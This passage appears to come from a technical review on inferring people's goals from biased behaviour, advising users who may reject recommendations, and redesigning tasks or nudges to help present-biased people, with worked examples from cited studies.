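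The simulated people moved around random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One type planned optimally and five were biased: naive about their present bias, sophisticated about it, short-sighted, overconfident about where their moves would take them, or underconfident about this. Each type came with and without random slips, for 12 in all. The network learned from 8,000 examples of behaviour, and in the version with known goals it was given the goals for 7,000 of them. The score is the share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would collect by following the inferred reward function.

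| Model of the person | Score, average of 12 types | Score, optimal person | Moves predicted correctly, optimal person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact planner, assumes the person is optimal | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Network, some goals known | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Network, starts from an optimal planner | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Network, neither assumption | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |

Networks that learned the person's bias did better than networks trained with a fixed assumption, which averaged 67.0% when they treated everyone as optimal and 79.7% when they treated everyone as noisy-rational. But a neural network only approximates planning, and the approximation lowered scores. With an optimal person, an exact planner scored 98.1%, about ten points more than the learned planners. It also beat them on all five biased types when there were no random slips, even though it wrongly assumed that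 these people were optimal. The task may have made that mistake less harmful, since a biased person who eventually reaches the best square still reveals where it is.

Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximate planning is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. Their results support this for people who don't slip. When people did slip, the exact planner's score fell below 9% for two of the six types. Across all 12 cases, the learned planners scored higher on average than the exact planner.

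Without either extra assumption, the network predicted an optimal person's moves better than any other method but learned almost nothing about what the person wanted. This is what one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Better networks could reduce the accuracy lost to approximate planning, but they would still need one of the extra assumptions. The assumption that people plan the same way across tasks is also strong, because people often have rules of thumb for particular tasks.

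### How much a small error matters

No human model will be exactly right, so a designer needs to know how much a small error in the model can affect the inferred goals. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that in the worst case it can cause a large error in them. Suppose a person sets a dial somewhere between 0 and 1, and the system tries to infer their ideal setting. People whose ideal is close to 0 are strangely attracted to a tiny range of settings around 1, and the system's model is correct except that it omits this attraction. If such a person chooses 1, the system infers that their ideal is near 1. Making the range narrower brings the model as close to the truth as one likes, but the error in the inferred goal stays just as large.

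A bias like this can be constructed for any set of observations, as long as the person's actions vary continuously. But it has to affect exactly the actions that the system happened to observe, and Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice. Under two conditions, they prove a more reassuring result:

average squared error in the inferred rewards ≤ (2/c) × D

D measures how much the person's behaviour differs from the model's predictions (as a Kullback–Leibler divergence), averaged over the situations the person gets into. With c = 1 and D = 0.02, the squared error is at most 0.04 on average, so a typical error is no more than about 0.2. Improving the model until D is 0.01 lowers this limit to about 0.14.

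The first condition is that exactly one reward function fits the data best. The second, called strong log-concavity, is roughly that each action indicates a single range of goals, and c measures how sharply it does so. This second condition can fail even on a grid of nine squares, although it seems natural, since making chocolate more rewarding shouldn't make someone who prefers chocolate more likely to choose vanilla. In the paper's counterexample, moving up is the best choice when a certain reward is at most 4 or at least 6, and a poor choice in between.

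In experiments with simulated biases, the inferred rewards became more accurate as the human model came closer to the person's behaviour. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate these players, then shifted the system's human model in steps from near-perfect play towards the imitation. The system's estimate of where the players were trying to land improved with each step.

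In these experiments, the system had to infer only the size of one reward or the position of the landing pad, so it couldn't have concluded that the players wanted to crash.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows that when the reward function could be anything, the noisy-rational model tolerates some errors, while a model that assumes perfect rationality tolerates none. Given enough data, the noisy-rational model leads to the optimal plan if, in every situation, the person takes the best action more often than any other and takes every action at least occasionally. The pattern of their mistakes doesn't otherwise matter. The guarantee fails when the most common choice isn't the best one, as when three people in four take the sure $100 although they would be better off with the gamble.

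That paper also required the system to know exactly how the person discounts the future, but presumed that a slightly wrong discount factor would do only slight damage. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that the damage can be large however small the error is. Suppose the person's discount factor is 0.9 per step, the system assumes 0.91, and a reward function gives 9,100 for entering a certain square and subtracts 10,000 for leaving it on the next step. Under the system's assumption, the later penalty counts for 0.91 × 10,000 = 9,100, so it cancels the reward for entering and the predicted behaviour doesn't change. The system therefore has no evidence against this reward function. With the true discount factor, the penalty counts for only 9,000, so visiting the square is worth an extra 100, which could outweigh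 everything the person cares about.

Small errors about what the person's actions lead to can do similar damage. A wrong rationality coefficient does not, because the inferred reward function still ranks all plans correctly.

A practical system may never consider a reward function as odd as the one with the 10,000 charge. Excluding such functions in advance could restore some protection, as long as the true one isn't excluded too. Hong and colleagues' experiments in effect did this by leaving only one number unknown. Skalse and Abate also object to how Hong and colleagues measure error. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change a person's preferences, but the measure treats it as a large error. The measure can also treat two reward functions as nearly identical because their values are close to zero, even if they rank every plan in opposite order.

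These results favour better human models when the possible goals are few and well understood. When the range of possible goals is wide, a more accurate human model does not guarantee a more accurate reward function. Even an exact model can be insufficient for people who discount hyperbolically. Skalse and Abate prove that these people's behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough to identify the best policy for them. In a longer synthesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate expect some ambiguity and misspecification to always remain, except perhaps in very narrow tasks.

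### What other evidence can add

A system can start with tasks whose goals are already known, as in one of Shah and colleagues' two versions. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) uses such tasks to learn what people wrongly believe about the effects of their actions. For example, a Lunar Lander player who underestimates inertia presses buttons that would work in the game as they imagine it. The method finds the imagined physics that best explains the player's choices, then uses it to infer goals in new tasks.

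One known task isn't enough, because the same choices would fit a person who believes that every button leads straight to the goal. Tasks with different goals help to rule this out. Another approach is to allow only imagined results that some real action could produce. A standard method learned accurate rewards from simulated people with false beliefs when it used the learned physics, but not when it assumed that they understood the real physics. In a study with 12 people, the learned physics explained the players' actions better than the real physics did.

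This approach relies on people pursuing the goals they have been set. It also assumes that their beliefs stay the same, although players improve with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that several other methods for modelling imperfect people share this assumption.

A system can also intervene instead of only watching. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) considers users with confirmation bias, which can make people learn more from good outcomes than from bad ones. From behaviour alone, the system can't distinguish such a user from an unbiased user in an environment with differently scaled outcomes. If it can set the size of an outcome, it can tell the two apart. But intervention can't rule out the reversed explanation of the tea drinker, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem holds even when the system knows how the person would respond to every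 situation, including any it might create.

Psychological research can supply a prior over planners, making present bias far more plausible than a habit of always choosing the worst option. But psychologists also have to make assumptions about goals. They can call the effect of social security numbers a bias only because they assume that nobody wants those digits to affect what they pay. Few people would dispute that assumption, but other judgements vary more. In one study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

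Asking people what they want can provide evidence that their other actions may not. A smoker who wants to quit can say so, even if their smoking doesn't show it. But answering is also behaviour, so the system needs a model of how answers relate to wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions affects what people say about their own values, and that people have blind spots about their own biases. The problem remains even with Christiano's imaginary table, which contains the person's answer to every possible question. Asking is still worthwhile in practice because people may make different errors when they describe their goals than when they pursue them, so the system can be more confident about a goal when words and actions agree. When they conflict, as they do for the smoker, the designer has to decide which should count for more.

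Knowing how someone reached a decision would also help. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a strong hand who calls a confident opponent. She may want to win and be judging by her cards, or want her opponent to win and be judging by his confidence. If her reasoning were a computer program, researchers could read it to find out which explanation is right. With a human brain, they would first have to work out what each part of the process represents.

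Many systems can be useful without fully knowing a person's values. An assistant that doesn't know why someone orders tea can put both drinks within reach. In Lunar Lander, Reddy and colleagues' assistant never infers the player's reward function. It uses the physics the player imagines to work out where they expect each button press to take the spacecraft, then chooses the action that actually takes it there. This corrects the player's control errors but leaves the destination up to them. Because the assistant has no model of the goal, it can't detect that a player is heading for the wrong place and will help them get there.

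## Advising someone who may reject good advice

Reddy and colleagues' Lunar Lander assistant replaces the player's button presses, so the player can't turn its help down. Many assistants, such as navigation apps and systems that recommend drug doses, can only suggest an action, and the driver or doctor decides what to do. If the person follows only some of the recommendations, an assistant that always recommends the best available action can leave them worse off than they would be with no advice.

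### How correct advice can do harm

*Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) illustrates this with a task of at most two choices. Going left at the start gives a reward of 0.5 and ends the task. Going right leads to a second choice, where right gives 1 and left gives −1, so the best plan is to go right twice. An inexperienced person would pick at random at the second choice, for an average reward of 0, so on their own they go left at the start and get 0.5.

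Now suppose an assistant recommends going right both times. The person accepts each recommendation with probability α, and otherwise does what they would have done alone. At the second choice, they go right with probability α + (1 − α)/2 and left with probability (1 − α)/2. The difference between these is α, so reaching the second choice is worth α on average. They reach it only if they accepted the first recommendation, which also has probability α, and otherwise they take the 0.5. This gives

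expected reward = (1 − α)/2 + α²

If the probability of acceptance, α, is 0.8, the person gets 0.74 on average, well above the 0.5 they earn alone. At α = 0.3 they get only 0.44. At α = 0.5 they do as well with advice as without it, and at any lower α above zero the advice is harmful. It can do harm because the first recommendation leads the person into a situation they can handle only with more help, which they may not accept.

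The harm can be much larger when mistakes are more serious. If going left at the second choice meant losing 1,000 instead of 1, the best plan would still be to go right twice. But someone who accepts 90% of recommendations would go left at the second choice 5% of the time, and they would lose about 44 on average if given this advice.

### Planning for rejection

To find better advice, the assistant can treat the person as part of the environment, as Carroll and colleagues' cooking agent did. It plans in a modified version of the task, in which its actions are recommendations that the person may refuse:

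T_α(s′ | s, a) = α · T(s′ | s, a) + (1 − α) · Σ π(b | s) · T(s′ | s, b)

Here T gives the original transition probabilities, a is the recommended action, and π is the person's own policy. The sum runs over the actions b the person might take after rejecting the advice. In the example, recommending left is worth 0.5 and recommending right is worth (1 − α)/2 + α², so the assistant recommends right only if α is above one half.

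Dieckow and Murena state that, with this method, advice from an assistant that knows α and the person's policy never makes the person worse off on average than they would be alone. The assistant could always recommend whatever the person was going to do anyway, which would change nothing.

In a test of the method, simulated users had to reach a target on a grid. Certain landmarks attracted or repelled them, leading them away from the best route. Across 20 random arrangements of these preferences, advice that took possible rejection into account earned more reward on average than advice that always named the best action, and the results varied less. The difference was largest when users rarely accepted advice.

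An assistant usually has to estimate α and the person's policy while advising them. Suppose it considers α = 0.3 and α = 0.8 equally likely, and the person would take the recommended action half the time without any advice. With advice, they take it 65% of the time if α is 0.3 and 90% of the time if α is 0.8. One accepted recommendation raises the probability that α is 0.8 from 50% to only 58%, but one rejection lowers it to 22%. If the person was certain to take the recommended action anyway, seeing them take it provides no information about α.

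In a layout with strongly repellent areas, an assistant that learned this way did about as well as one that knew the user's parameters from the start, as long as users accepted no more than 30% of the advice. With users who moved at random, it did about as well as an assistant that always recommended the best action. Results were worst when the assistant greatly overestimated how often the user would accept. In the two-choice example, an assistant that believes α is 0.8 when it is really 0.3 will recommend right and lower the person's average to 0.44. The opposite mistake reduces the average more, from a possible 0.74 to 0.5, but leaves the person no worse off than they would be alone.

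### Repairs and prescriptions

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, had already developed much of this mathematics for professionals who receive recommendations from software. In their model, the professional follows the advice with some probability, called the adherence level, and otherwise sticks to current practice. They prove that, at any adherence level between 0 and 1, there are tasks in which advice designed for perfect adherence does worse than current practice by an arbitrarily large margin.

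Their simulations better indicate the losses in more ordinary tasks. In one, a machine wears out gradually and an operator decides each period whether to repair it. If the operator repairs it only when advised to, advice that ignores non-adherence can reduce the return by up to 13.34% compared with the best advice. There is no loss when the operator follows at least 88% of the recommendations.

In the other simulation, a doctor chooses between a low, medium and high dose for a patient whose condition can worsen. If the doctor always follows the advice, the best advice is a low dose in the two mildest conditions and a high dose in the three more serious ones. Ignoring non-adherence worsens results by up to 6.52% if the doctor's habit is always to give the low dose, 0.97% if it is the medium dose, and almost nothing if it is the high dose. A designer therefore needs to know what people do when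 they reject advice, as well as how often they reject it.

An exact estimate of adherence matters less. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that when adherence could lie anywhere in a range, planning for the lowest value gives the best guaranteed result. If people follow more of the advice than that, the result is at least as good as planned. The best advice for a given minimum adherence is also the same whether people refuse at random or at the worst possible moments.

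When each decision stands alone and every recommendation is equally likely to be followed, the system should recommend the best action, even if the person might reject it. This could apply to a doctor who makes a single decision for each of a series of unrelated patients. But people may be more willing to accept advice that is close to what they already do. Suppose a doctor normally prescribes 10 mg, and changing to 20 mg would bring a benefit of 6 while changing to 30 mg would bring 10. If the doctor would accept the first change 70% of the time and the second 20% of the time, recommending 20 mg brings an average benefit of 4.2 and recommending 30 mg only 2. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet extend their method to cases like this, where adherence depends on the recommended action.

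Advice can also change how willing someone is to accept more of it. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026) models patients who receive a daily treatment recommendation from a digital health programme. Each patient has an "engagement state" that determines how likely they are to follow the next recommendation. A demanding recommendation can lower engagement. Following the advice can lower it further through fatigue, or raise it by making the patient more confident. The programme therefore has to weigh the benefit of today's recommendation against its effect on whether the patient follows later ones, while learning how each patient responds. In one of Dieckow and Murena's simulations, users became less and less likely to accept advice, and the assistant learned to save its suggestions for critical moments.

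### Learning someone's goals and biases while advising them

So far, the assistant has known what counts as a good outcome. De Peuter and Kaski (2022) designed an assistant that starts without knowing the person's goals or biases and infers both from how the person responds to advice. The "zero-shot" in their title, *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, means that the assistant has no earlier record of the person to learn from.

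In their model, the person first thinks of an action, using the noisy-rational formula, and then decides whether to switch to the assistant's suggestion:

P(switch) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [Q(suggestion) − Q(own choice)]))

Q is how good an action looks to the person, and β is the rationality coefficient. With β = 2, they accept a suggestion that looks better by 1 about 88% of the time and one that looks worse by 1 about 12% of the time. A biased person may reject an excellent suggestion because it looks bad to them. A rejection can therefore mean that the assistant has misjudged the person's goals, or that a bias led the person to reject good advice.

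The assistant updates its estimates of the person's goals and biases after every response, and chooses suggestions partly to improve those estimates. For example, a suggestion that only people with a certain bias would reject can help to identify that bias better than one that everyone would accept.

In the first experiment, simulated people planned a day trip by choosing among 100 attractions. Each person was interested in some of 20 topics and had a limited tolerance for admission fees. About half also had an anchoring bias, which made them resist large changes to their plan and refuse to consider any attraction more than 500 metres from their current route. After two interactions, the assistant identified the person's biases with 95% accuracy. It could then stop recommending distant attractions to people who would reject them.

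De Peuter and Kaski compared this assistant with systems that first learned what the person wanted and then planned the trip for them. Over 75 simulated trips, people with the assistant had better plans after at least 18 actions. When none of the people had the bias and the assistant knew this, 9 actions were enough. One other version of the assistant assumed that everyone had the bias and another assumed that nobody did. Both did worse than the original after 11 interactions. Before that, inferring the bias didn't help, because there were still good attractions nearby to suggest.

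In the second experiment, a simulated manager decided how much of three products to make in each of 50 periods. Some managers overestimated demand and paid to store unsold stock, while others underestimated it and lost customers.

| Who decides, and with what help | Average total reward |
|---|---|
| Manager alone | 123.7 |
| Automated system that first watches the manager | 165.6 |
| Manager, with an adviser that assumes no bias | 175.5 |
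| Manager, with an adviser that infers the bias | 185.5 |
| Automated system that knows the true goal | 187.6 |

The adviser that inferred the bias did almost as well as a system that knew the goal from the start. But most of its benefit came from giving advice at all, because an adviser that wrongly assumed managers were unbiased still achieved about five sixths of the improvement.

De Peuter and Kaski attribute much of advising's advantage over automation to the person's ability to reject bad suggestions. If the assistant misjudges someone's interests and suggests a dull museum, that person can ignore the suggestion, whereas an automated system would put the museum in the plan. This protection fails if a bias makes the bad suggestion attractive. Advising also takes more of the person's time, since the manager had to make all 50 decisions. Automation did better when managers could make only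 a few decisions themselves.

The simulated people behaved according to the same kind of model that the assistant used to understand them, so the experiments do not test what happens when that model is wrong. The method was also slow, taking about ten hours of processor time for each simulated day trip.

### Allowing or overruling a proposal

Some assistants act unless the person objects. Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022), in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, study teams of this kind, which they call centaurs because a human and an AI act as one. At each step the AI proposes an action, and the human either allows it or overrules it with a different one. Overruling has a cost, c, which represents the effort of taking over. The human overrules a proposal if

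V − Q(proposal) > c

where V is the value the human expects from their own best action and Q(proposal) is the value they expect if they let the AI go ahead. The human in the main version of the model is also optimistic about the AI. They assume that it will do what they want from the next step onwards, so they judge each proposal as if it were the last disagreement.

The AI cannot directly observe c or how the human sees the task, so it treats both as hidden variables in a POMDP and learns about them from the human's responses.

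One experiment uses a version of Alice's map. The human has asked a self-driving car to take them to the vegetarian café but, like Alice, will want to stop for a doughnut on the way (k = 7.5). If the penalty for overruling the car is close to zero, the human takes control and the car can't prevent the stop. If the penalty is at least 0.4, the human lets the car drive past the doughnut shop. Between 0.21 and 0.4, the human overrules the direct route but allows a detour that is two steps longer and avoids the shop. The car tries the direct route first and switches to the detour after the human overrules it.

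This detour helps someone who asked for help eating well. But it works because objecting is not quite worth the effort, and the same reluctance could lead someone to let a proposal through that serves someone else's interests.

A second experiment also used a simulated human, who greatly overestimated how often their moves would fail, especially diagonal ones. The AI inferred this mistaken belief within about ten steps and then did better than either the human alone or an AI that ignored the human's likely objections. When the researchers gave the mistaken belief to the AI instead, it learned from being overruled and came to act much as the human would have. An assistant that treats every rejection as a human error would fail to correct its own mistakes in this way.

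Disagreements are harder to resolve when the human and the AI interpret the evidence differently. Çelikok and colleagues describe a rover that collects valuable rocks and has a sensor for judging them from a distance. The AI knows that the sensor is accurate, but the human thinks it is poor. Suppose a rock is equally likely to be good or bad, and the AI believes the sensor is right 95% of the time while the human believes it is right 55% of the time. After one favourable reading, the AI is 95% sure that the rock is good and the human is only 55% sure. The human would need eleven favourable readings in a row to be 90% sure. Driving to the rock to look might be quicker than taking that many readings, so the AI may be right but have no practical way of convincing the human.

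### Helping someone who forgets

People may also reject advice, or need it, because they have forgotten something. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models a user who acts sensibly on what they remember but whose memory is unreliable. The approach is closely related to resource-rational analysis.

The simulated user moves through a T-shaped maze. An object in a room at the bottom shows which arm of the T contains the reward, so the user has to look at the object, remember it and walk to the matching arm. At each step, every stored sighting has the same chance of disappearing, called the decay rate. With a decay rate of 0.4, a single sighting has a 22% chance of lasting three steps (0.6³). With three sightings of that age, the user has a 52% chance of remembering at least one.

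The researchers used reinforcement learning to find the best behaviour for each decay rate. Users with perfect memory looked once and went straight to the reward. Users with a decay rate of 0.4 looked at the object several times before leaving, and those with a rate of 0.7 sometimes forgot on the way and went back to check. Users who remembered nothing guessed without looking. Someone who didn't know about the memory problem might think the users with rates of 0.4 and 0.7 were dithering.

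To help such a user, an assistant has to estimate their decay rate and what they currently remember. It can't track the user's beliefs in the usual way, by updating them one step at a time, because forgetting a sighting changes what the user believes about everything that followed. There are soon too many possible memories to check them all.

Zhu and colleagues use a nested particle filter, which replaces the full set of possibilities with a manageable sample. The outer layer contains candidate decay rates. For each of these, an inner layer contains examples of what a user with that decay rate might now remember. After every move, the filter does the following:

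1. It simulates another step of forgetting in each example.
2. It works out what a user with those memories would believe, and how likely they would be to make the observed move.
3. It gives more weight to the examples that made the move likely, and to the decay rates whose examples did well overall.

For example, suppose a user saw the object two steps ago and now turns back. The user has a 19% chance of having forgotten it if their decay rate is 0.1, and a 91% chance if it is 0.7. If the two rates were equally likely beforehand and users turn back only when they have forgotten, the probability of the higher rate rises to 83%.

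In simulations, the average error in the estimated decay rate was 90% lower after 45 steps than after the first, and 95% lower after 78. Most of the improvement came within two or three trips through the maze. The filter sometimes took longer to distinguish between similar rates, such as 0.4 and 0.6, because they can lead to the same moves. It also had important advantages, because it started with correct models of how the maze worked, what form the forgetting took and how a user with each decay rate would behave.

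The researchers then trained an assistant that could do nothing, remind the user of something they had seen, or recommend a move. Reminders carried a small penalty and recommendations a larger one. The assistant learned to leave users alone when their decay rate was 0.3 or lower. Between 0.4 and 0.8, it gave many more reminders and recommendations, often just before the user chose an arm. At 0.9 and above, it relied more on recommendations, since these users would probably forget a reminder immediately.

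These results depend on simulated users who always believe a reminder but accept a recommended move only when they are unsure what to do. Someone who is confidently wrong would therefore ignore the recommendation but could still benefit from a reminder. Real people might distrust reminders or find them irritating. Zhu and colleagues report which kinds of help the assistant chose, but not how much more often users found the reward.

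### Evidence from real people

All of the experiments above used simulated users, but there is evidence that rejected advice is a problem in practice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment at a car parts retailer, where merchants overrode a decision tool 71% of the time and profitability fell by 5.77%. They also cite the World Health Organization's finding that long-term adherence to treatment for chronic illness can be as low as 50%.

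Not all of these rejections are mistakes. The merchants' changes raised profits for products at an early stage, when the tool had little sales history to learn from, and lowered them for products in decline. In the warehouses of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, workers packed some orders in smaller boxes than the software recommended because they knew which items would fold or compress. When researchers changed the recommendations for orders where workers were more than 50% likely to overrule the software, the rate of overruling fell by 19.3% and packing time fell by 4.5%. This supports predicting rejections and adjusting the advice, although the adjustment was simpler than those the planning methods above would make.

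People may also keep rejecting good advice because they have no way to find out that it is good. A doctor who rejects a recommendation to take a biopsy never learns what it would have shown. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a theoretical model in which even a rational person can overrule an accurate system indefinitely for this reason.

Experiments with people also suggest that the best action is not always the best advice. Çelikok and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Elmalech and colleagues in which people sometimes did better when the system gave them suboptimal advice, because optimal advice can be too hard for people to accept. *Improving Human Sequential Decision-Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested short tips derived from records of how earlier participants played a game. The tips captured strategies that players find hard to learn, and they significantly improved performance.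 People followed some tips more often than others, and they combined the tips with their own experience to discover strategies that the tips did not mention.

An assistant can also teach someone how to decide instead of recommending an action. In *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids* (2022), an AI system produced instructions for planning further ahead, and participants used them while choosing a mortgage or planning a road trip. Their average score for far-sighted planning rose from 50.8% to 83.3% in the mortgage task and from 35.1% to 63.8% in the road trip task. Their decisions also improved. In the mortgage task, a randomly chosen participant with the instructions would do better than a randomly chosen participant without them about 78% of the time.

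These two experiments predate ChatGPT, so they do not show how people respond to an adviser built on a language model. Such an adviser can answer objections and explain its reasoning, so the probability of acceptance depends partly on how well it argues. An assistant that plans with a fixed α would miss this effect. One that learns which arguments work on a particular person might get more good advice accepted, but it could do the same for bad advice.

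Another approach is to narrow the person's options instead of recommending a single action. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2026) use an AI agent to remove some of the available actions and let the person choose among the rest. They report that a person and a system can do better together this way than either does alone. The person doesn't have to judge when to trust the AI, but can't choose an action that it has removed.

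## Changing the task or the choices so that a biased person does better

A designer can change a task instead of advising someone about it, for example by removing bad options, charging for delay, splitting a large job into small ones, or changing what the person gets if they do nothing. This approach, often called environment design, still needs a model of human behavior, because the designer has to predict how a biased person will respond to the new task.

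### A charge for delay

The economist George Akerlof once put off posting a parcel for months, deciding each day to send it the next day. Kleinberg and Oren (2014) use this story in *Time-Inconsistent Planning* to show how present bias produces procrastination.

Suppose posting the parcel is a burden of 10 in time and effort, each day's delay adds 1, and immediate burdens feel twice as large as later ones. Posting today feels like 20. Waiting until tomorrow feels like 12, with 2 for today's delay and 10 for tomorrow's posting. A naive person therefore waits, and faces the same comparison the next day. If the parcel has to go within ten days, they post it on the tenth, for an actual burden of 19 instead of 10.

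Doubling immediate costs has the same effect on choices as multiplying later ones by b = 0.5. If posting costs c and a day's delay costs x, posting today feels cheaper when

x > (1 − b)c

In this example, the person posts the parcel on the first day if a day's delay costs more than 5. A day's delay already costs 1, so any extra charge above 4 a day is enough, and the person never pays it.

A charge that is too small to overcome someone's bias makes them worse off. Suppose the extra charge is 4.50, which raises the daily cost to 5.50. Someone with b = 1/3 would post the parcel on the first day only if delay cost more than 6.67 a day. They still wait until the tenth day, and their total cost is 59.50 instead of the 19 it would be without the charge. A daily cost of 10 would work however strong the bias, but it would be harsh on anyone with a good reason to wait. Requiring everyone to post on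 the first day would also prevent procrastination, but it would be harsh on the same people.

### Projects with several steps

Kleinberg and Oren represent longer projects as task graphs. Each point is a stage of the project, and each arrow is a task that takes some effort and leads to another stage. At every stage, the person compares the routes to the end, counting the effort of the next task in full and multiplying the effort of later tasks by b. They do the first task on the route that seems to take the least effort, then compare again.

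In one of the paper's examples, b is 0.5 and there are three routes:

| Route | Cost of each task | Real total | How it feels at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16, 2, 2 | 20 | 18 |
| B | 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 16 |
| C | 8, 2, 16 | 26 | 17 |

The person sets out on route B, which shares its first task with route C. After that task, the rest of B feels like 12 and the rest of C like 10, so they switch to C, the most expensive route. If the designer removes the option to switch, the person completes B and saves 2 compared with C. If the designer removes the shared task, only route A is left and the person saves 6. In this model, removing options can never help someone who has no present bias.

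People may also give up partway. Suppose a project has two tasks, which take 1 and 4 units of effort, and finishing it brings a reward worth 7 units. With b = 0.5, the reward always feels like 3.5. At the start the work feels like 3, so the person does the first task. The second task feels like 4, so they quit, having spent 1 unit of effort without getting the reward. Splitting the second task into two tasks of 2 units each solves this, because the remaining work feels like 3 after the first task and 2 after the second.

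Sometimes a project has to include a route that nobody will complete. Belova, Dementiev and colleagues (2024), in *How to Guide a Present-Biased Agent Through Prescribed Tasks?*, describe a PhD student with b = 1/3 and a reward of 24 for finishing, which feels like 8. She can choose among three routes, all of which start with a research project that costs 6:

- The first route continues with projects that cost 2, 2 and 2.
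- The second continues with projects that cost 1 and 6.
- The third shares the project that costs 1 with the second route, then continues with projects that cost 3 and 7.

Left alone, she plans to take the first route, changes her mind twice and ends up on the third, for a total cost of 17.

Her supervisor is most interested in the final project on the second route. If the supervisor offers only that route, it feels like 8⅓ at the start, more than the reward, so she never begins. If the supervisor instead removes only the end of the third route, the first route feels like exactly 8, so she starts on it and then switches to the second.

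This change lowers the student's total effort from 17 to 13, but the first route would have taken only 12. The supervisor chose the second route for their own reasons, and the plan works because the student wrongly predicts what she will do later.

### How hard it is to find the best changes

A computer can easily check a proposed change by simulating the person's choices. Finding the best change is much harder because the number of possible combinations grows quickly. In a project with 100 tasks, there are about 79 million ways to remove up to five of them and more than 19 trillion ways to remove up to ten. Belova and colleagues prove that a method that avoids this growth in general is unlikely to exist, even when the designer wants the person to complete only one particular task.

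Good approximations can be hard to find too. Belova and colleagues cite a result by Albers and Kraft about the smallest reward that will get someone to finish a project when the designer can also remove tasks. If a widely held assumption in computer science is true, no efficient method can always get within a factor of √n/3 of that reward, where n is the number of stages. For a project with 900 stages, the factor is 10.

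Belova, Dementiev and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent*, let the designer add tasks as well as remove them, and looked for the fewest changes that would work. Their method is efficient when the graph is nearly a tree, with few paths that split and rejoin, and when the routes to the end have only a few different total costs. They prove that the problem can still be hard on a tree-like graph if the costs vary widely. They argue that real projects are often simple enough for this method, because people organise work in layers and rarely plan hundreds of steps ahead.

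These results cover the worst case and assume that the designer knows every cost and the exact value of b. In a small project, the designer can try every change, and a wrong estimate of b is probably the greater danger, as it was with the parcel.

### Nudges and the cost of thinking

A nudge changes how options are presented without removing any of them or materially changing incentives, so a large charge for delay would not count as one. The best-known example is automatic enrolment in retirement plans, which employees can leave. According to *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), automatic enrolment raised participation among new employees in the United States from 49% to 86%.

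Designers usually find nudges by intuition and trial and error. *Optimal nudging* (Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths, 2020) presents an algorithm that chooses them, based on resource-rational analysis. A nudge makes some facts easier to consider. The algorithm looks for the nudge that maximises the average value of a person's choice minus the effort of thinking, within a limit on how much easier it can make the decision overall. It predicts the person's behaviour by assuming that they decide whether to consider each fact as if it were the last one they would look at. This strategy is not quite optimal, but it is quick to compute and predicts people's behaviour nearly as well as the optimal strategy does.

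For the experiment, Callaway and colleagues recruited 150 people to choose among six gambles, each with three possible payoffs. Some payoffs were visible, while others took up to four clicks to reveal, and each click deducted a point. Uncovering everything would have used up 36 points on average. The algorithm chose where to remove six clicks in half of the rounds, and the researchers removed six at random in the other half. Participants earned 89.66 points per round with the algorithm's nudges and 81.55 with the random ones. Better choices accounted for 7.60 points of the difference, and fewer clicks for the remaining 0.51.

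However, the algorithm had an advantage over the random method because it used the true payoffs, including the hidden ones, to decide which clicks to remove. A system with this information could have just named the best gamble instead. Outside the laboratory, a designer rarely knows how much each option is worth to each person. The designer also has to infer how people think, whereas in this experiment their clicks revealed this.

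A follow-up paper, *Optimal nudging for cognitively bounded agents* (2023), tested several common nudges in a similar game. Players chose a basket of prizes and could pay to see how many of each prize it contained. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, report the average earnings of the human players:

| Nudge | Points without it | Points with it |
|---|---|---|
| One basket is the default | 161 | 175 |
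| A random basket suggested at the start | 171 | 171 |
| A random basket suggested after the player has chosen | 171 | 174 |
| Information about one prize costs less | 168 | 175 |

In another test, an algorithm revealed some of the contents at the start. Every player saw six numbers. Players earned 163 points when all six were chosen at random, 170 when three of them were the most extreme numbers (a reasonable guess at what would help), and 175 when the algorithm chose three of them.

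The default was the basket with the most prizes, so it was the best choice for anyone who valued all prizes equally. Players chose that basket 51% of the time when it was not marked as the default and 88% when it was. This raised average earnings, but a default can mislead someone with unusual preferences. *Reason Defaults* describes a partial remedy, which is to explain why an option is the default and who should choose something else.

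People increasingly delegate choices to AI agents, which may respond to nudges differently from people. Cherep and colleagues found that several older models, including GPT-4o, accepted the default every time. Stronger reasoning models, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, accepted it about as often as people did. Nudges optimised for people also worked well on those models.

Callaway and colleagues' method treats a nudge only as a change in effort, but people may also wonder why somebody has presented the options in a certain way. *Nudges for Thinkers* disputes the common view that nudges work because people are lazy and limited thinkers, and argues that people actively work out what to do. The two explanations can lead to different predictions about, for example, employees who are enrolled in a retirement plan by default. If they stay because leaving takes effort, the default should work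 whoever chose it, but if they take the default as advice, it should work less well at a company they distrust.

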